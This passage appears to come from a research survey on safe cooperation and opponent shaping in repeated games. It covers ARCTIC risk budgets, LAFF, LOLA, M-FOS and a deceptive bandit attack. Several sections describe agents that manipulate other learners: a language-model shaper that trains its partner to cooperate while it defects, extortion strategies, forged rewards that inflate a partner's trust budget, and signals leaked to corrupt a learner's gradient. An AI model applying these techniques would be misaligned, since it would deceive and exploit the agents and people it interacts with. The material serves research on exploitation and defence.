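In larger groups, one truthful neighbour is enough to penalise a defector that reports its rewards, but it cannot penalise a defector that stays silent. Altmann and colleagues concede that no incentive scheme based on self-reported signals can do so, and they suggest random audits for future work.

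## Guaranteeing a minimum payoff while cooperating

None of the incentive methods limits what an agent can lose by trusting its partner. An agent can set such a limit without judging whether the partner is honest. It works out the payoff it could guarantee on its own, decides how far below that it is willing to fall, and cooperates only as much as this margin allows. The guarantee holds for every strategy the partner might play, including lying and betrayal.

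### What one cooperative move costs

The amount an agent can secure on its own is the minimax value, v = max_σ min_τ E[u(σ, τ)], where σ is the agent's strategy and τ the opponent's. Suppose the agent cooperates with probability α in the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far (R = 3/4, S = 0, T = 1 and P = 1/4). Its expected payoff is

- (1 − α)/4 against a defector
- 1 − α/4 against a cooperator.

For every α, the agent's payoff is lower against a defector than against a cooperator, so the defector is the worst case. The agent does best against a defector with α = 0, which confirms that v = 1/4. Cooperating with probability α lowers its worst-case payoff by α/4, so the agent is epsilon-safe only if α ≤ 4ε. With ε = 0.01, it may cooperate at most 4% of the time. The Stag Hunt has the same minimax value and the same limit because S and P, the payoffs an agent gets against a defector, are the same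 in both games.

A perfectly safe agent (ε = 0) cannot cooperate in a one-round game, and repeating the game does not by itself change this. Over 100 rounds, the agent must guarantee itself a payoff of at least 25, but it can earn at most 1/4 per round against a partner that always defects. If it cooperates before its partner does, it may finish below 25 with no way to catch up, so two perfectly safe agents would defect in all 100 rounds.

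When its partner cooperates, the agent earns at least 3/4 in that round, which is 1/2 more than it would get from mutual defection. It can then cooperate with a defector twice, losing 1/4 each time, and still have at least as much as if both had defected throughout.

### Risking only what the agent has won

This way of budgeting comes from research on agents that model their opponents and play the best reply to the model. Such an agent can lose a lot if its model is wrong, but also if it is too cautious. In a Rock-Paper-Scissors tournament between 25 programs, the one that played the minimax strategy, choosing each move with equal probability, came 20th.

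McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, introduced epsilon-safe strategies as a compromise. In each round, their algorithm considers all the strategies that are safe at the current ε and picks the one that the model rates highest. It then updates the budget:

ε ← ε + f(t + 1) + V − v.

Here V is the expected payoff of the agent's strategy against the action the opponent actually took, and f is a small positive allowance that shrinks over time. The agent can take more risk after a good round and less after a bad one.

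The agent's expected total cannot fall below the floor by more than the sum of the allowances it has received, f(1) + f(2) + ⋯ + f(T). McCracken and Bowling set f(t) = β/t, where β is the gap between v and the lowest payoff in the game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma β is 1/4, so the allowances add up to about 1.3 over 100 rounds, or 0.013 per round. The sum keeps growing, but so slowly that the average shortfall tends to zero. When McCracken and Bowling added the algorithm to each of the 24 modelling programs in the tournament, 15 scored significantly higher and none significantly lower.

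In a game of fixed length, this still allows some loss. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2012), in *Safe opponent exploitation*, removed that loss for two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) recounts that Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that no agent could exploit an opponent without endangering the minimax value v. Their 2012 solution relies on "gifts", which an opponent gives when it plays a strategy that is not a best reply to some equilibrium strategy of the agent's. That equilibrium strategy earns v even against a best reply, so it earns more than v against a gift. The agent tracks this surplus and never risks more than it has accumulated. In one version, called Risk What You've Won in Expectation, the agent risks the surplus as it accumulates. In another, it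 plays an equilibrium strategy until the surplus covers the full risk of playing the best reply to its model of the opponent, and then switches to that reply.

The words "in expectation" are essential, because an agent that risked its actual winnings would not be safe. Suppose it plays two rounds of Rock-Paper-Scissors for stakes of 1, choosing at random in the first. If it wins by luck and then risks the 1 it has won, a well-informed opponent wins it back, and the agent ends with 0. If it draws or loses the first round, it plays safely in the second and expects to end with 0 or −1, respectively. The three cases are equally likely, so the agent expects to lose 1/3 in a game whose minimax value is 0. The opponent made no mistake in the first round, so the agent had no surplus to risk.

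In a zero-sum game, an opponent gives gifts only by mistake, but in a social dilemma it may give them on purpose because a gift lets the other agent cooperate in return without falling below its guaranteed minimum payoff. Both agents then earn more than that minimum.

### How ARCTIC builds up trust

Roman and colleagues turned this idea into a method for social dilemmas called Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation (ARCTIC). They call ε, the amount the agent is willing to lose, "risk capital".

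An ARCTIC agent combines two beliefs about its opponent. Under the adversarial belief, pᴬ, the opponent answers the agent's strategy in whatever way hurts the agent most. Under the cooperative belief, pᶜ, the opponent rewards cooperation. If the agent cooperates with at least a threshold probability x, the opponent will cooperate at least as much in later rounds as it does now. Otherwise, the opponent will cooperate no more than it does now. The agent's working belief is the mixture

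p = (1 − ε)pᴬ + εpᶜ.

ε starts at 0, so at first the agent treats its opponent as an adversary. In each round it plays a best reply to p and then updates the budget:

ε ← min(ε + E[u] − v, 1),

where E[u] is the expected payoff of its strategy against what the opponent played. A cooperative partner thus raises ε, which gives the cooperative belief more weight and makes the agent more willing to cooperate. Defection lowers ε again.

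The mixture limits the agent's risk. Under the belief p, the agent's best reply is worth at least v, because its minimax strategy already guarantees v. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, replacing the cooperative part of the belief with the adversarial one lowers the expected payoff by at most ε. The agent therefore expects at least v − ε against the worst possible opponent.

If payoffs span a range K instead of 1, the limit becomes v − Kε. ARCTIC agents also weigh future rounds, whose combined payoff spans much more than 1. With the discount factor of 0.9 that Roman and colleagues use in their simulations, a partner that cooperates in all later rounds instead of defecting is worth about 9 × 3/4 = 6.75 to the agent. By their condition for cooperation, the agent will cooperate with probability 1/2 once 6.75ε reaches the immediate loss of 0.125, at ε ≈ 0.019. It then risks 0.125 in that round, although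 ε is only 0.019. Roman and colleagues infer that ARCTIC is safe from the results of Ganzfried and Sandholm, whose agents risk no more than the current ε. The inference would hold exactly if ARCTIC agents also chose only among strategies that are safe at the current ε.

Another difficulty is that if two ARCTIC agents start with a budget of ε = 0 and never make mistakes, both will defect and earn exactly v, so neither budget ever grows. In the simulations, agents took a random action 5% of the time, and occasional accidental cooperation could start the budgets growing. Designers can also start ε above zero, but this gives up perfect safety.

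### How quickly cooperation can grow

Roman and colleagues then ask how much cooperation an agent loses by starting with a small budget. Let α_k be its probability of cooperating in round k, counting from 0. They assume that the partner responds to the agent's cooperation one round later, so that the agent's expected payoff in round k is v + dα_{k−1}. The gain d measures how strongly the partner responds, and in round 0 there is nothing yet to respond to. Since cooperating with probability α risks α(P − S), the agent's budget allows

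α_k = (ε + d(α_0 + α_1 + ⋯ + α_{k−2})) / (P − S),

up to a maximum of 1. From round 2 on, this is the same as α_k = α_{k−1} + Cα_{k−2}, with C = d/(P − S). Such a sequence grows by a factor that approaches Φ = (1 + √(1 + 4C))/2 per round, which for C = 1 is the golden ratio.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, P − S is 1/4. Suppose that ε = 0.01 and that mutual cooperation exceeds the floor by d = 1/2. Then C = 2 and Φ = 2, so the permitted probability roughly doubles each round.

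| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted probability of cooperating | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.84 | 1 |

After six cautious rounds, the agent can cooperate fully. With a budget a hundred times smaller, 0.0001, it would need only twelve cautious rounds. Under the same assumptions, the cautious start with ε = 0.01 lowers the agent's total return by about 2.2 compared with full cooperation from the beginning, which is about 3% of its return in a 100-round game and 0.3% in a 1,000-round game. The conflict between safety and cooperation therefore shrinks as the game gets longer, provided the partner responds.

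Proposition 5 of the paper states this as a lower bound on what an epsilon-safe agent loses against a cooperative partner:

loss ≥ (I/T)·V − dε(1 − Φ^(I+1))/(1 − Φ).

V is the best total return available against that partner over T rounds, and I is the number of cautious rounds, which equals −log_Φ(ε) rounded up, or T if T is smaller. The first term is the value of full cooperation during the cautious rounds, and the second subtracts what the agent earns from partial cooperation in those rounds.

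The exact numbers in this bound are wrong. In the example above, I is 7 and the formula gives a minimum loss of about 3.9, but the agent loses only 2.2. One reason is that the proof shows α_k ≤ εΦᵏ by induction from α_0 = ε, but its definition gives α_0 = ε/(P − S), which is 0.04 here rather than 0.01. The last step of the proof also omits the minimax payoff that the agent keeps earning during the cautious rounds. Correcting both errors lowers the bound but preserves the main result, which is that the number of cautious rounds grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε and, beyond a certain point, does not depend on the length of the game.

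The assumption about the partner's response is also slightly optimistic. In the actual Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that cooperates with probability 0.04 while its partner is still defecting loses 0.01, which uses up its budget. If the agent deducts all such losses and the partner copies the agent's probability from the previous round, the permitted probabilities of cooperation are 0.04, 0, 0.12, 0, 0.36, 0, 1, 0.08, and 1 from then on. Steady cooperation begins two rounds later than in the table, but the growth is still exponential. Against a constant defector, the agent would lose 0.01 in the first round and nothing afterwards.

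### Results over 100 rounds

Roman and colleagues trained neural network agents on both games, with the cooperation threshold x set to 0.5. They compared ARCTIC agents with ordinary reinforcement learners and with agents that always hold the cooperative belief. The table gives each agent's average total over 100 rounds.

| Agent | Prisoner's Dilemma, with a copy | Prisoner's Dilemma, against a defector | Stag Hunt, with a copy | Stag Hunt, against a defector |
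|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 25.01 | 25.00 | 99.53 | 0.13 |
| Cooperative belief only | 55.21 | 9.89 | 98.66 | 0.34 |
| ARCTIC, ε starts at 0 | 34.12 | 24.82 | 27.02 | 24.85 |
| ARCTIC, ε starts at 1 | 45.35 | 24.64 | 73.36 | 24.60 |

ARCTIC limits the damage from defectors in both games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent with only the cooperative belief earned 9.89 against a defector, so it cooperated in about 60% of rounds. The ARCTIC agent fell short of the floor of 25 by no more than 0.2. A perfectly safe agent, which starts with ε = 0, should expect at least 25, so the trained networks evidently only approximate the strategy that the theory describes.

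The guarantee greatly reduces cooperation between copies. Two ARCTIC agents earned 34.12 each in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where full cooperation would have earned them 75 each. If both agents cooperate with the same probability α, each expects 1/4 + α/2 per round, so this score corresponds to cooperating about 18% of the time. The threshold explains part of the gap, since agents that cooperate just often enough to meet x = 0.5 would earn 50. Even agents with only the cooperative belief earned at most 55.21. The rest of the gap is probably because two cautious agents build up their budgets slowly.

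Caution lowers payoffs even more in the Stag Hunt, where ordinary learners cooperate almost perfectly with one another. Two ARCTIC agents earned only 27.02 each, barely above the floor, but an ARCTIC agent paired with an ordinary learner earned 94.31 because the learner cooperated first.

Starting with a budget of ε = 1 raised the agent's score with a copy of itself from 34.12 to 45.35 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and from 27.02 to 73.36 in the Stag Hunt, while its score against a defector fell by at most 0.25. This is the largest budget ARCTIC allows, but it is only 4% of the 25 that the agent can secure over 100 rounds.

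Tit-for-tat does better still in the Prisoner's Dilemma, scoring 75 against a copy of itself and 24.75 against a defector. ARCTIC could be more useful in games where no single action counts as cooperating and there is nothing simple to copy, but Roman and colleagues tested it only on these two games.

### What a deceiver can still take

The floor limits a deceiver's opportunities but does not remove them. If an agent with an ARCTIC-style budget faces a partner that cooperates for 96 rounds and then defects, ε has already reached its cap of 1. Each round of cooperating with a defector uses up 1/4 of that budget, so the agent keeps cooperating for the last four rounds. The partner finishes with 76 and the agent with 72, although both would have earned 75 by cooperating to the end. Defecting earlier is less attractive because the agent stops cooperating once its budget runs out. A partner that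 defects with six rounds left earns no more than it would by cooperating to the end, and one that defects before then earns less.

A patient exploiter can do better by cooperating long enough to fill the agent's budget, then cooperating in only a third of rounds. If the agent always cooperates and its partner cooperates with probability q, the agent expects 3q/4 per round and the partner expects 1 − q/4. At q = 1/3, the agent gets exactly its minimax value of 1/4, so its budget never shrinks and the partner could continue indefinitely, earning about 0.92 per round. Roman and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their method protects against an adversary that wants to hurt the agent, but a selfish partner can still take nearly all the gains above the agent's minimax value.

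DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021), in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*, try to make such behaviour unprofitable. They illustrate the problem with a game of Chicken in which each player can yield or insist.

| | Other yields | Other insists |
|---|---|---|
| Agent yields | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25, 1 |
| Agent insists | 1, 0.25 | 0, 0 |

The agent can secure its minimax value of 0.25 by yielding. Yielding is also its best reply if the other player commits to insisting. The agent then gets its full minimax value and the other player gets 1, so a guarantee based on the minimax value is met even though the agent is being bullied. Any agent that simply learns the best reply to its opponent can be bullied in this way.

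DiGiovanni and Tewari use as their benchmark the egalitarian bargain, the agreement that maximises the smaller of the two players' gains over their minimax values. In Chicken, the players toss a public coin to decide who yields, and each earns 0.625 on average. An agent is *non-exploitable* if no bully can average more than the bully's share of this bargain in the long run. An opponent is a bully if both the agent cannot get close to a chosen standard of fairness against it and the opponent would earn more than its egalitarian share if the agent played its minimax strategy.

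Their algorithm, Lead and Follow Fairly (LAFF), works through a sequence of strategies, moving on whenever its average payoff falls short of the current target:

1. It starts by learning the best reply to the opponent.
2. If this pays too little, it tries to impose the bargain most favourable to itself. (LAFF will thus bully a partner that tolerates it.)
3. It then tries to impose the egalitarian bargain.
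4. As a last resort, it plays its minimax strategy.

Between these steps, LAFF returns to learning the best reply, with a lower target each time. While learning, it checks whether its average payoff has fallen below the fairness standard by more than its learning errors could explain. If so, it stops adapting and plays its part of the egalitarian bargain, punishing the opponent for deviations where necessary.

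Punishment works only if it costs the opponent more than cheating gains. Suppose the opponent earns u per round under the bargain and can gain at most r by cheating once. LAFF can respond by holding it to its own minimax value μ for K rounds. The bargain is enforceable by a margin m > 0 if

Ku ≥ Kμ + r + m.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, u = 3/4, μ = 1/4 and r = 1/4, so one round of punishment is enough for any margin up to 1/4. In Chicken, no extra punishment is necessary. If LAFF follows the coin and the bully always insists, the bully gets 1 on heads and 0 on tails, for an average of 0.5, which is less than the 0.625 it would have earned by following the coin too.

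LAFF averages 0.125 against this bully, half its minimax value. An agent that refuses to reward bullying must sometimes accept less than it could secure by giving in, so it cannot guarantee both non-exploitability and a minimum payoff against every opponent. DiGiovanni and Tewari therefore exclude from their minimum-payoff guarantee any opponent that earns more than the egalitarian share against minimax play. LAFF protects itself by deterrence, which works only on opponents that can anticipate its response or learn from it.

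Their tournament shows the same trade-off. Averaged over 11 games, a bullying program earned 0.85 to 0.91 per round against a standard reinforcement learner, depending on which side it played, but only 0.61 against LAFF. The reinforcement learner earned 0.63 to 0.68 against the bully, and LAFF earned 0.49 to 0.55. LAFF did worse than the reinforcement learner, which gave in, but it removed most of the bully's advantage. When DiGiovanni and Tewari simulated a population in which successful programs became more common, LAFF on average took over the whole population.

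The non-exploitability guarantee is proved for two players who know all the payoffs, and it holds with high probability. It covers only opponents that follow a fixed rule based on the last few rounds, not a bully that changes its rule as it learns. The game must also be long enough for LAFF to distinguish unfair treatment from bad luck. DiGiovanni and Tewari used 200,000 rounds, and in three of their games LAFF still kept falling short of its target against some opponents that were not exploiting it. They add that a fixed standard of fairness can prevent cooperation with a partner whose standard is different but reasonable.

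### When the floor itself is uncertain

All the budgets above depend on knowing v. In a large game the agent has to estimate it, and an error affects every round. Suppose an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma estimates its minimax value as 0.20 instead of 0.25. Against a constant defector, it seems to gain 0.05 in every round of mutual defection. It can use this imaginary surplus to cooperate 20% of the time, which lowers its total payoff by 5 over 100 rounds. If the estimate is too high, the agent counts losses that did not occur and may never start to cooperate.

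Poker researchers face a related problem because the full game is too large to solve exactly. They solve a simplified version instead, and the resulting strategy may itself be exploitable. Jeary and Turrini therefore replace the minimax value with the worst-case payoff of the agent's own starting strategy. Their agents can then exploit weak opponents without falling below this floor, but how much protection it gives depends on the starting strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a starting strategy that cooperates half the time has a floor of 0.125, while one that always cooperates has a floor of 0, which gives no protection.

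Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, likewise argue that the traditional definition of safety is too strict when even a strategy that does not try to exploit anyone can be exploited. They propose a weaker standard, adaptation safety, partly to address opponents that deliberately mislead the agent's model. Researchers continue to explore departures from equilibrium play. For example, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, train a poker agent to take advantage of suboptimal play.

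Some methods have guarantees for games that are closer to social dilemmas. In *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, Damer and Gini don't assume that one player's gain is the other's loss. Their agent weighs its confidence in a prediction about the opponent against the risk it is willing to accept. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* covers games with several states and a fixed number of stages. Its algorithm keeps a set of strategies that very probably includes the opponent's real one, and the agent's expected payoff stays above the minimax value with high probability.

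ARCTIC also needs a way to recognise cooperation. For games without a labelled cooperative action, Roman and colleagues propose that an agent treat its partner as cooperative if the agent's own rewards have often exceeded v. In Cleanup, however, the benefits of cleaning arrive late and reach everyone, so an agent cannot tell from high rewards which partner produced them.

If an agent counts incentive rewards from others as part of its payoff, a deceiver can easily defeat this test by filling the agent's budget with fake ones. A single reward of 50, like those Nikkhoo and colleagues' adversary sent, would raise ε to its cap at once, and the sender could refill it every round. The agent would then keep cooperating at a loss while its records showed a surplus. To guarantee its minimum payoff, the agent would have to count only rewards that other agents cannot forge.

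Even with the right value of v and honest payoffs, an agent may never find the best way to cooperate. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one opponent might always cooperate, while another might cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. DiGiovanni and Tewari point out that no algorithm can guarantee a best reply to both. The agent can tell them apart only by defecting, which permanently ends cooperation if it faces the second opponent.

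*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) proves a more general result. For any number of actions per player above two, it constructs a repeated game and a finite set of candidate strategies for the agent. Whatever the agent does, some adaptive partner will leave it with a lower average payoff than the best candidate would have earned. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) notes that changing the agent's first move can alter what its opponents do much later, even if every player has limited memory. A budget like ARCTIC's does not capture these effects, because it records what the agent has won and lost but not what it would have won by playing differently.

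## Steering how another agent learns

If an agent learns by a fixed rule, anyone who knows the rule can predict how a given experience will change the agent's policy, and can then act to produce that experience. LIO agents do this by giving other agents extra rewards, but extra rewards are not necessary. In a repeated game, an agent's ordinary moves help determine which of its partner's actions earn high rewards, and so what the partner learns.

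This too is opponent shaping, which *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) defines as acting to manipulate a co-player's learning dynamics. The shaper does this without sending a message that could be false or a reward that its partner could refuse.

### Looking one learning step ahead

The first such method was LOLA, which Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*. It starts from a *naive learner*, an agent that treats its partner's policy as fixed and follows the gradient of its own return. If agent 2 is naive, its next update is Δθ² = η∇₂V², where V² is its expected return, ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to its policy parameters θ², and η is its step size. Like the central planner of Baumann and colleagues, agent 1 looks one such update ahead, but it maximises only its own return:

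V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²) ≈ V¹(θ¹, θ²) + (Δθ²)ᵀ∇₂V¹.

Agent 1's update follows the ordinary gradient ∇₁V¹ plus a shaping term, η(∇₂V¹)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V². The factor ∇₁∇₂V² measures how a change in agent 1's policy would alter the direction in which agent 2 learns, and ∇₂V¹ measures how a change in agent 2's policy would affect agent 1's expected return.

The Prisoner's Dilemma used so far (R = 3/4, S = 0, T = 1 and P = 1/4) shows what the shaping term does. Suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability a after its partner defects and a + ρ after its partner cooperates, so that ρ measures how strongly it reciprocates. If the partner cooperates with probability q, the average payoffs per round in a long game are

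- 1/4 + 3q/4 − (a + ρq)/4 for agent 1
- 1/4 + 3(a + ρq)/4 − q/4 for the partner.

The partner's payoff changes with q at the rate (3ρ − 1)/4, so a naive partner learns to cooperate only if ρ is greater than 1/3. A naive agent 1 would never raise ρ that far, because its own gradient lowers both a and ρ. LOLA's shaping term adds 3η(3 − ρ)/16 to the gradient for ρ and nothing to the gradient for a, so it encourages conditional but not unconditional cooperation. With q = 1/2 and ρ = 0, the shaping term outweighs the ordinary gradient of −1/8 if η is greater than 2/9.

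Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = −1, S = −3, T = 0 and P = −2, using policies that depend only on the previous round. Pairs of naive learners ended in mutual defection. Pairs of LOLA agents with exact gradients mostly learned tit-for-tat and averaged −1.06 per round over 50 training runs, close to the −1 of full cooperation.

These agents could read each other's policy parameters. Agents that had to estimate the parameters from observed moves cooperated less reliably in the Coin Game, a grid world in which picking up the other agent's coins counts as defecting. About 60% of the coins they collected were their own colour, compared with about 80% for agents that knew the parameters.

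### From reciprocity to extortion

An agent that knows its partner will keep learning can do better than tit-for-tat. If a = 0 in the example above, agent 1 never cooperates after a defection. Compared with mutual defection, agent 1 gains q(3 − ρ)/4 per round and its partner gains q(3ρ − 1)/4. Under tit-for-tat (ρ = 1), the two gain equally. At ρ = 1/2, agent 1 gains five times as much as its partner, yet the partner still does best by always cooperating. As ρ falls towards 1/3, the partner's gain approaches zero and agent 1's average payoff approaches 0.92, which is also what the patient exploiter of a risk budget earns. A smaller ρ also weakens the partner's gradient, so a greedier shaper waits longer for cooperation.

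Strategies that tie the two payoffs together in this lopsided way are called *zero-determinant extortion*. Press and Dyson discovered them in 2012, and a later shaping method, M-FOS, learned one without being programmed with it. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) treats a whole run of learning as one game. In each move, the shaper chooses its policy for the next episode, and after the episode the partner updates its own policy as usual. The shaper's score is its total return over all the episodes. M-FOS learns by trial and error how its choices affect this score, so it doesn't need a formula for the partner's learning rule.

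The table gives average payoffs per round in the experiments of Lu and colleagues, which used the same payoffs as the LOLA experiments and let each pair learn for 100 updates.

| First agent | Second agent | First agent's payoff | Second agent's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Naive | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA | LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| LOLA | Naive | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS | M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |
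| M-FOS | Naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS | LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |

LOLA earned more than its naive partner, but the partner also did better than it would have with another naive learner. M-FOS pushed the naive learner's reward below −2, which the learner could have secured by always defecting. Extortion alone cannot push a partner below that level if the partner always finds its best reply. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then switched back and forth between extorting it and simply defecting, faster than the learner could adjust.

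Faster learning would not have been a complete defence. Lu and colleagues also trained M-FOS against a partner that saw each new policy in advance and computed its best reply. M-FOS still averaged −0.71, with a policy close to zero-determinant extortion. It could do this because it determined the two options from which the partner always chose the better one.

M-FOS extorts or reciprocates depending on its training partners. To get two M-FOS agents to cooperate, Lu and colleagues first trained them against naive learners, then gradually replaced those learners with other M-FOS agents. Most of the resulting policies resembled tit-for-tat. An M-FOS agent that scores well with copies of itself may therefore still exploit a simpler learner.

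Foerster and colleagues found no gain from using a more elaborate version of LOLA against LOLA itself, but they warned that a broader search might find a way to exploit it. Lu and colleagues later found such an exploit, shown in the table, by training M-FOS with a genetic algorithm. The other search method they tried, a standard policy gradient method, produced near-equal payoffs of −1.03 and −1.02. Failure to find an exploit with one training method is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

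### Shaping from observed moves alone

In these small games, M-FOS could see its partner's policy. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) removed this advantage and moved the experiment to language models. Both players were copies of gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, and each chose an action by answering with a single token. The naive player's prompt contained the rules and the previous round's actions. The shaper's prompt also contained a running count of each combination of actions played.

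Each training trial had five episodes of 20 rounds. The naive player updated its weights after every episode to increase its return from that episode. The shaper updated only after each trial, to increase its total return, so its training rewarded moves that increased this return by influencing the naive player's later updates. After training, each pair played 100 games with fixed weights. The table gives average payoffs per round.

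| Game | Two naive players (each) | Shaper | Its naive partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching Pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 |

The Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs here are four times those of the running example, so the victim could have secured 1 per round by defecting. It earned 0.10 because it had learned to almost always cooperate with a partner that almost always defected. Extortion could have earned the shaper at most about 3.67. During training, the shaper first cut back its cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while to keep the victim cooperating, and finally cut most of the cooperation that remained.

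Extra information does not explain the result. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one of two naive players a count of the outcomes so far in the episode, both still earned 1.00 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Shapers also succeeded against partners that initially cooperated about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time.

The weights were fixed during the final games, so the scores do not show whether the victim would eventually have recovered. Recovery might be slow, as it can be for an LIO recipient whose rewards have stopped. The experiments also used only one small model and games with two actions, and the players could not talk. Conversation would give a shaper more ways to influence its partner, but it might help the partner recognise that it was being shaped.

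Shaping helped both players in the last two rows of the table. In the Stag Hunt, nine out of ten naive pairs settled on the safe but poorer option, while the shaper led its partner to the better one. In the modified Prisoner's Dilemma, raising the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 made that its best outcome. The partner earned 2.86 instead of 1.00, even though its own payoff table was unchanged. In both games the partner was as open to influence as the victims were, and it did well only because the shaper's payoffs favored the same outcome.

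In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to serve as an agent's learning rule, which they called DUOS. After each match, the network uses the agent's own record of moves and rewards to update the agent's policy. It has no access to the partner's policy, parameters or rewards. DUOS was trained to maximise the agent's return over a long series of matches. In 40% of its initial training it faced a copy of itself, in another 40% a naive learner, and in the rest partners that almost always cooperated or almost always defected.

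By the end of 50 matches of the Prisoner's Dilemma against DUOS, a naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds, while DUOS cooperated in only 16.4%. Two DUOS agents learned to cooperate with each other in 99.8% of rounds. Lee and colleagues then replayed the matches against the naive learner with DUOS fixed at its final policy from the start, and the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. It had therefore learned to cooperate from the way DUOS's policy changed over the matches, which a check of the final policy alone would not have revealed.

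Lee and colleagues also trained opponents to exploit DUOS and added them to its training. In Matching Pennies, this reduced a measure of its exploitability from 0.376 to 0.144. Both values were measured against the exploiters they managed to train, so a better exploiter might gain more against DUOS.

### Convergence results and the opponents they assume

Shaping can also backfire when both agents attempt it. LOLA assumes that its partner is a naive learner, and *COLA* (2022) points out that this assumption is inconsistent for any other type of learner. When Lu and colleagues had two LOLA agents play Chicken, where a crash gives each player −100, the agents averaged −85.96. Each kept heading straight at the other, apparently because it predicted that the other would learn to swerve.

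Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018) prove in *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* that the same fault can keep LOLA from settling at an equilibrium. In their example, two riders on a tandem face opposite ways and choose efforts x and y. The first wants to minimise a loss of (x + y)² − 2x, and the second a loss of (x + y)² − 2y. Ordinary gradient learners can settle wherever x + y = 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, LOLA agents settle where x + y = 4/3, because each pedals harder to make the other ease off. If the riders share the effort equally, this raises each rider's loss from 0 to 4/9.

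Letcher and colleagues' remedy, Stable Opponent Shaping (SOS), reduces the shaping term when that term conflicts with a more stable update and as the agents approach an equilibrium. They prove that SOS converges to stable fixed points if it starts close enough to one and takes small enough steps. The theorem holds for any number of players and all sufficiently smooth games, apart from some degenerate cases, but it assumes that every player follows SOS. It also doesn't establish how the players share the payoffs at the point they reach.

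A newer method, Advantage Alignment, makes different assumptions about the partner. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, build it on the *advantage* A, which is how much better an action is than the agent's average in the same situation. Agent 1 replaces its own advantage at step t with

A*ₜ = A¹ₜ + βγ(Σ_{k<t} γ^{t−k}A¹ₖ)A²ₜ.

The sum in brackets measures how well the interaction has gone for agent 1 so far. If it is positive, agent 1 becomes more likely to repeat actions that coincide with a good outcome for agent 2, and if it is negative, less likely. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this produced policies close to tit-for-tat.

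The derivation assumes that the partner learns to maximise its own return and picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the return it expects from that action. A deceptive partner need not do either. The method also estimates A² from the partner's rewards, so a partner that can misreport its rewards could distort the update.

Duque and colleagues prove that the added term vanishes at a Nash equilibrium, so agents already at one stay there. The proof doesn't show that agents will reach an equilibrium, and mutual defection is also one. In the Coin Game, their agents avoided exploitation by a partner that always defects. However, Lee and colleagues left the method out of their tournament because their own implementation failed a check against the published results.

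In a follow-up study, *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) applied Advantage Alignment to a simulation of companies and investors facing climate risk. Its agents accumulated more total wealth than standard learners. To explain the cooperation, the researchers argue that an agent's estimates of its future returns lag behind its improving policy early in training. Its past advantages then look positive on average, which biases it towards actions that help the others. The bias fades as the estimates catch up. All the companies shared one set of policy parameters and all the investors shared another, so the experiment does not show how such agents would fare with a company that trained differently.

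### The deceptive bandit

A convergence theorem can also fail to protect agents that do not try to shape how others learn. In *The Deceptive Bandit Problem*, Tang, Abdelgalil and Poveda (2026) showed how a player can corrupt another's learning by exploiting its random exploration. They study *bandit* learners, which observe only the cost of the action they took and must experiment to learn which way to adjust it.

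Suppose each of two players picks a number, x₁ or x₂, and wants to minimise a cost J₁ or J₂ that depends on both. In every round, player 1 shifts its action by a small amount δ, up or down at random. Writing μ₁ = ±1 for the direction, it plays x₁ + δμ₁, observes the cost, and moves x₁ in proportion to −J₁μ₁/δ. On average, this compares the cost of going up with the cost of going down:

[J₁(x₁ + δ, x₂) − J₁(x₁ − δ, x₂)]/2δ ≈ ∂J₁/∂x₁.

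Player 2 explores in the same way. Its random shifts don't bias player 1's estimate as long as they are independent of player 1's.

Now suppose that player 2 receives a leaked signal Θ about μ₁ before it acts. The signal can be noisy or sometimes missing, provided that on average it moves with μ₁ by some factor Γ. Player 2 adds cδΘ to its own action, where c is a number it chooses. Whenever player 1 tries going up, x₂ now tends to shift by cΓδ as well, and player 1 attributes the combined effect on its cost to its own move. With several dimensions, where Γ is a matrix, its average gradient estimate becomes

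E[ĝ₁] = ∇₁J₁ + cΓᵀ∇₂J₁ + O(δ).

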